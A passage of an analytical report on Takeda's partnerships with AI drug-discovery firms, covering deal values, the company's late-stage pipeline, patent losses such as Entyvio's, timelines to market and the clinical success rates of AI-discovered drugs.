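The expected payment depends heavily on the assumptions. If only half the programmes reached human trials, it would fall to $85 million, or 5% of the headline figure. If all four drugs entered trials and had the 14.3% success rate that Schuhmacher and colleagues found for large companies, it would rise to about $295 million, or 17%. Using separate averages for Iambic's initial research areas makes little difference, giving about $175 million if two of the drugs were for cancer and two for immune diseases.

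The milestone payments are also worth less at signing because they would come years later. Suppose the drugs enter trials three years after signing, and the approval and sales payments come after 12 years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $170 million is worth about $80 million on the day of signing. Iambic's actual upfront payment of $27 million would then be about a quarter of the total instead of 1.6%. Research funding and royalties would add to what Iambic receives.

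A larger headline total may therefore not mean a bigger commitment. Insilico's agreement with SK Biopharmaceuticals has about $2.5 billion in milestones but only $18 million upfront, according to pharmaphorum's *Insilico and SK Bio forge $2.5bn AI neuroimmunity alliance* (2026). Its headline total is about four times that of Takeda's agreement with Insilico, but Takeda's near-term payments, including milestones, are more than three times SK's upfront payment.

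## How the AI programmes fit Takeda's pipeline

None of Takeda's late-stage drugs came from Nabla Bio, Iambic or Insilico. Takeda found a few of them itself and bought or licensed the rest. It needs their sales to replace those of older drugs that are losing patent protection. A drug first designed with AI in 2026 is unlikely to reach patients before the mid-2030s, so it belongs to a later generation.

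### The late-stage drugs

The table shows Takeda's main late-stage drugs as of December 2026. The sales figures are estimates of peak annual sales that Takeda gave investors in December 2024, and they assume that each drug wins approval. A dash means the drug was not among those estimates.

| Drug | Disease | Where it came from | Status | Estimated peak sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oveporexton (Orzeyful) | Narcolepsy type 1 | Takeda's own laboratories | On sale in the US, Japan and China | $2–3 billion |
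| Rusfertide (Mimrylo) | Polycythemia vera, a blood cancer | Protagonist Therapeutics, 2024 licence | On sale in the US | $1–2 billion |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Nimbus, 2023 purchase | Under review in the US and Europe | $3–6 billion |
| Elritercept | Anaemia in myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood cancers | Keros Therapeutics, 2024 licence | Phase III | $2–3 billion |
| Mezagitamab | Two immune diseases, of the blood and the kidneys | Takeda's own antibody research, with help from XOMA | Phase III as of January 2026 | $1–3 billion |
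| Fazirsiran | A genetic liver disease | Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals, 2020 licence | Phase III | $1–3 billion |
| Arcotatug tavatecan (TAK-921) | Gastric and pancreatic cancer | Innovent Biologics, 2025 licence | Positive gastric cancer results | – |
| TAK-928 | Lung and colorectal cancer | Innovent Biologics, 2025 licence | Late-stage trials | – |
| TAK-881 | Immune deficiencies | Takeda's plasma business, much of which came with Shire | Filed with the FDA | – |

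The six estimates add up to between $10 billion and $20 billion a year. That is too high as a forecast, because some of the drugs will probably fail or sell less than Takeda hopes.

Takeda paid about $6 billion upfront for the six drugs it bought or licensed from Nimbus, Protagonist, Keros, Arrowhead and Innovent. That is more than 30 times the highest estimate of its near-term payments to its three AI partners, $186 million, which excludes Iambic's research costs and access fee. When Andy Plump announced his retirement, the trade publication PharmaVoice reported that he had built much of the pipeline through partnerships and had looked to China for possible blockbusters.

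Some observers see this dependence as a weakness. 印南 (2026) asks in *武田薬品新CEOに課せられた課題､｢自社研究力の低下｣｢外部導入品の高値づかみ｣から脱却できるか* whether Julie Kim, Takeda's new CEO, can reverse the decline in its research strength and stop it from overpaying for other companies' drugs. AI could help with both if it lets Takeda produce more good candidates itself. But the AI partners are also outside companies, and Takeda will owe them milestone payments, and in some cases royalties, on what they find.

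#### Oveporexton, the main in-house success

Oveporexton is the best evidence that Takeda's own scientists can still find an important drug. People with narcolepsy type 1 have lost most of the brain cells that make orexin, a signalling molecule that keeps people awake. Oveporexton is a pill that activates one of orexin's receptors, OX2R. The FDA (2026) approved it for adults on 5 August.

Two 12-week Phase III trials compared oveporexton with placebo. Up to 69% of patients on oveporexton could stay awake in a quiet room for at least 20 minutes, compared with none on placebo, according to Grossi (2026), in *Oveporexton Improves Wakefulness and Cataplexy in Narcolepsy Type 1*. Between 67% and 84% of those on oveporexton reached a normal score on a sleepiness questionnaire, compared with 12% to 17% on placebo. The most common side effects were frequent urination and temporary insomnia.

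Before oveporexton, Takeda tested another orexin drug, TAK-994, but stopped the trials in 2021 because some patients developed liver damage. The problem was with the molecule rather than its target, OX2R. A model like Iambic's Enchant should help to avoid such problems, but neuroscience is not on Iambic's initial list of research areas. Antibodies, such as those Nabla designs, are poorly suited to OX2R because few of them get into the brain. Insilico's agreement is therefore the most likely of the three to produce a successor to oveporexton.

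Analysts expect orexin drugs to become a multibillion-dollar market (Bell, 2026, *Takeda approval ushers in new wave of sleep drugs*). Takeda will have to share that market with other companies that are developing orexin drugs.

#### The two drugs from Innovent

Takeda licensed two cancer drugs from Innovent, a Chinese company, in October 2025, the same month it signed its second agreement with Nabla. It agreed to pay $1.2 billion upfront, including $100 million for Innovent shares, according to Big Molecule Watch's *Takeda and Innovent Biologics Enter Collaboration Agreement* (2025). Milestones and an option on a third drug could bring the total to $11.4 billion. The upfront share is therefore about 11%, compared with two thirds for zasocitinib and 1.6% for the Iambic agreement.

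Arcotatug tavatecan is an antibody–drug conjugate. Its antibody binds claudin 18.2, a protein on many stomach and pancreatic cancer cells, and delivers a toxic small molecule to them. Takeda told shareholders that the drug significantly lengthened survival in patients with advanced stomach cancer who had already had other treatment. The company plans to apply for approval in Japan in the year ending March 2028. It has rights to the drug everywhere except Greater China.

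TAK-928 is a protein drug with two parts. One blocks PD-1, a brake on the immune system's T cells, and the other is a modified form of interleukin-2, which stimulates those cells. Takeda will lead joint sales with Innovent in the United States and has sole rights in other countries outside Greater China. In mid-2026 Takeda presented lung cancer data at a major oncology congress, according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Takeda Pharmaceutical Co Ltd Earngs Call* (2026).

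Nabla's agreement covers drugs of this general kind, since a multispecific also binds more than one target. A drug designed by Nabla would cost Takeda much less upfront than the average of $600 million it paid for each Innovent drug. But Innovent had already tested its drugs in patients, and most drugs at the design stage, where Nabla starts, will never get that far.

### Which products are losing protection

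Takeda has already had one large patent loss. Generic versions of Vyvanse, its drug for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, reached US pharmacies in August 2023. Its worldwide sales fell from about ¥460 billion in the year to March 2023 to about ¥350 billion in the year to March 2025. They have kept falling, and Takeda (2026) blames Vyvanse for a 1.7% drop in total revenue in the year to March 2026. Combined sales of Vyvanse and Takeda's other off-patent products fell by 43% that year, according to Fierce Pharma's *Takeda, slimming down for 'new era,' plots 4,500 layoffs* (2026).

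The table gives approximate worldwide sales from Takeda's results for the year to March 2025. The patent dates are for the United States.

| Product | Use | Annual sales | Loss of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse | Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | ¥350 billion | August 2023 |
| Trintellix | Depression | ¥125 billion | December 2026 |
| Takhzyro | Hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder | ¥220 billion | Early 2030s |
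| Entyvio | Inflammatory bowel disease | ¥910 billion | 2032, if its later patents hold |

Entyvio matters most because it brings in about a fifth of Takeda's revenue. The 2032 date depends on patents that cover its formulation, dosing and manufacture. A company that makes a biosimilar, a close copy of a protein drug, could challenge those patents in court or reach a settlement with Takeda for an earlier date. Biosimilars usually take sales more slowly than generic pills, so Entyvio's sales may fall more slowly than Vyvanse's did.

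At ¥160 to the dollar, Entyvio and Takhzyro together sell about $7 billion a year. Takeda's sales estimates for oveporexton, rusfertide and zasocitinib add up to between $6 billion and $11 billion. The three launches could therefore replace the sales of both products, but at the low end they would fall short even before covering Trintellix.

They still bring in little of Takeda's revenue. In the six months to September 2026, the products Takeda calls new launches brought in about ¥96 billion, or 4% of its ¥2,407 billion revenue. That group includes five products besides the three drugs above, and oveporexton was not yet on sale.

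Zasocitinib may also help to replace Entyvio in ulcerative colitis. Takeda has finished the Phase II study, which had been due to run until August 2027. The company says more patients went into remission on the drug than on placebo by week 12. The result was "nominally significant" at one of the two doses, meaning it passed the usual statistical threshold without a full correction for multiple tests. If Phase III goes well, Takeda could have a pill for the disease at about the time Entyvio loses protection.

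### What Takeda cut

Takeda withdrew from cell therapy over about 18 months. Cell therapies are treatments made of living cells, often immune cells altered to attack a cancer. In February 2024 Takeda dropped three cell therapies made from each patient's own cells, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Takeda’s cancer prospects dim further*. In May it moved its lead cell therapy, which used donor cells, from cancer to autoimmune disease, and in autumn 2025 it stopped the rest.

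By then Takeda had no active cell therapy trials. It cut 137 jobs, looked for a partner to take over the technology and wrote off ¥58 billion ($394 million), according to BioSpace's *Takeda Exits Cell Therapy Amid Strategic Pivot*. Most of the write-off related to technology from GammaDelta Therapeutics, which Takeda had bought in 2021. The write-off is more than twice the highest estimate of near-term payments to the AI partners.

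Takeda bought into a promising technology early and gave it up after four years. Plump told Fierce Biotech that the reason was "not cost" but the science, because the field had not got beyond a few blood diseases to solid tumours, where the need is greatest. Takeda could give up on AI in the same way, but the risk is smaller this time because it has bought services and licences rather than whole companies.

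Takeda moved its cell therapy resources to its three remaining types of drug: small molecules, protein drugs and antibody–drug conjugates. This choice applies to new research, and the late-stage pipeline still includes other types. Fazirsiran, for example, is a short piece of RNA that switches off a gene, and rusfertide is a peptide, a chain of amino acids much shorter than a typical protein. Neither Nabla nor Iambic has a published record in RNA drugs.

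In May 2025 Takeda disclosed that it had dropped more than ten other projects, including soticlestat, an epilepsy drug that had failed in Phase III. A year later it removed TAK-004, a peptide for nausea and vomiting, for strategic reasons. Three earlier peptides for the same problem had failed after disappointing data, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda 0 for 4 against nausea and vomiting after axing another asset*. Takeda also dropped a dementia drug when it ended its alliance with Denali Therapeutics.

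The large savings in 2026 come mostly from elsewhere in the company. Fierce Pharma reports that Takeda expects its new restructuring to affect about 4,500 jobs in the year to March 2027 and to cost about ¥170 billion. It is centralising corporate functions, removing layers of management and simplifying processes. It expects to save about ¥100 billion in the first year and more than ¥200 billion a year by 2028.

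The later figure equals about 30% of Takeda's annual research and development budget, so the company can easily afford the AI agreements. But it also plans to spend the savings on launches and late-stage trials. Takeda has also lost some of the people who would use the new tools. About 680 employees left under a 2025 redundancy programme in Japan aimed mainly at sales representatives and researchers, according to 印南.

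### When a programme started in 2026 could reach the market

If Takeda and one of its partners started work on a new target in early 2026, the standard path would take about 14 years. The first column below splits this into five years before human trials and nine years of trials and review. In the second column, AI cuts the time before human trials to two years, about what Iambic achieved with IAM1363. The third column also assumes an unusually quick clinical programme of six years.

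| | Standard path | Two years to the first human trial | Two years, then fast trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| First human trial | 2031 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Approval | 2040 | 2037 | 2034 |
| Delay after Entyvio's 2032 patent date | 8 years | 5 years | 2 years |

Fast trials are possible in some diseases. Oveporexton went from the start of Phase II in early 2023 to US approval in about three and a half years. Its effect was large, and patients felt it within weeks. A cancer drug that has to show longer survival, or a drug for a slow disease such as pulmonary fibrosis, usually needs much more time. The third column is therefore a best case for a few diseases, and AI accounts for only three of the six years saved.

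Even in that case, the drug would arrive too late to offset the start of Entyvio's decline. Entyvio went on sale in 2014 and took about ten years to reach its present sales, so a drug approved in 2037 might not reach peak sales until the mid-2040s.

The AI programmes could help more with the next round of patent losses. US law lets a company extend a patent to make up for time spent in trials, but the extended patent can last at most 14 years after approval. Drugs that launch in 2026 and 2027 could therefore face copies from about 2040, or earlier if a challenger wins in court.

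On the standard timeline, a replacement would reach the market just as oveporexton and zasocitinib lost protection. With the three years saved, it would arrive in 2037, and its sales would have time to grow before the older drugs lost protection. This is the strongest commercial argument for starting now, but one programme would not be enough, because at average success rates Takeda would need to put about 15 drugs into Phase I to expect one approval.

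AI may help sooner with drugs that already exist. Takeda says it used AI to reformulate a rare-disease medicine that it now wants to test in a much more common disease. The expected treatment schedule was impractical for so many patients, but the new version might need only one vial and about two minutes. Takeda has not named the drug or published the data. A project like this can skip most of the early work, so it could affect sales years before any molecule from Nabla or Iambic.

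### Whether AI improves the odds in trials

Choosing drugs that work is worth more than saving three years. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad count of trial results for drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies, and it covered the period up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase I, 21 had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 that had finished Phase II.

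The count is out of date and was always too small to settle the question. With 24 drugs, the true Phase I rate could plausibly be between 68% and 97%, which still looks better than Chancellor's industry average of 47.3%. For Phase II, the range is 12% to 74%, which includes the average of 28.0%.

The newest count, from the IQVIA Institute in 2026, is less favourable, with a 75% success rate in Phase I and no clear advantage in Phase II. The table shows what each result would mean for a drug entering Phase I if success rates in all later stages matched Chancellor's averages.

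| Basis | Phase I | Phase II | Chance of approval | Drugs needed for one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 47.3% | 28.0% | 6.7% | 15 |
| IQVIA Institute, 2026 | 75% | 28.0% (assumed) | 10.6% | 9 |
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 87.5% | 40% | 17.7% | 6 |

Much of the gap between the last two rows depends on ten drugs in Phase II, four of which succeeded. If one of those four had failed, the chance of approval in the bottom row would be 13.3% instead of 17.7%.

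#### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that the Phase I results are weak evidence about AI. Many of the drugs act on targets that other companies had already shown to be safe, so one would expect a high pass rate. Small companies also have strong reasons to move a drug forward, because investors may leave if the company stops it. The groups also differ, since the AI companies chose different diseases and targets from the industry as a whole, and nobody assigned drugs to AI or conventional methods at random.

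Success rates also depend on how "success" and "AI-designed" are defined. Takeda's TAK-004 finished its Phase I trial and then left the pipeline. It could count as a success if the measure is completed trials, but it would be a failure under Chancellor's method, which is based on whether a drug moved on. Some writers call zasocitinib AI-designed, although its developers relied on physics simulation. In a group of ten drugs, adding or removing one like that can change the success rate by five percentage points or more.

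The failures in Phase II also fit the sceptics' view. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 proved safe in 2023 but relieved itching and inflammation no better than placebo. In 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. In both cases AI had helped to choose the target or the disease to treat. Takeda most needs to improve its success rate in this part of drug research.

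#### The reply

Supporters can fairly answer that these drugs came from older software. A drug that finished Phase II in 2023 usually began as a project before 2020, when AlphaFold2 did not yet exist. None of the counts includes drugs made with JAM-2 or NeuralPLexer3, so neither the good results nor the bad ones show how well these models work. Takeda therefore made its decision without clinical evidence for the models it is using.

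A better molecule may also help in Phase II. Many drugs fail because patients cannot tolerate a dose high enough to work. A more selective molecule could allow a higher dose, as may have happened with zasocitinib. The benefit should be largest where biologists already trust the target and earlier molecules have fallen short, as TAK-994 did against OX2R.

AI might also improve the choice of target. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed from Phase I to launch as those without it. Models that search genetic data for links between targets and diseases could raise Takeda's odds of success more than better binding predictions would. However, the Nabla and Iambic agreements are mainly about designing molecules.

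If AI let Takeda send three drugs into Phase I for every two it sends now, Takeda could expect 50% more approvals, even if each drug's odds of success stayed the same. It would also have to pay for 50% more trials, which cost far more than the design work. Stopping weak drugs early would reduce that cost, but it would also lower Takeda's Phase I success rate.
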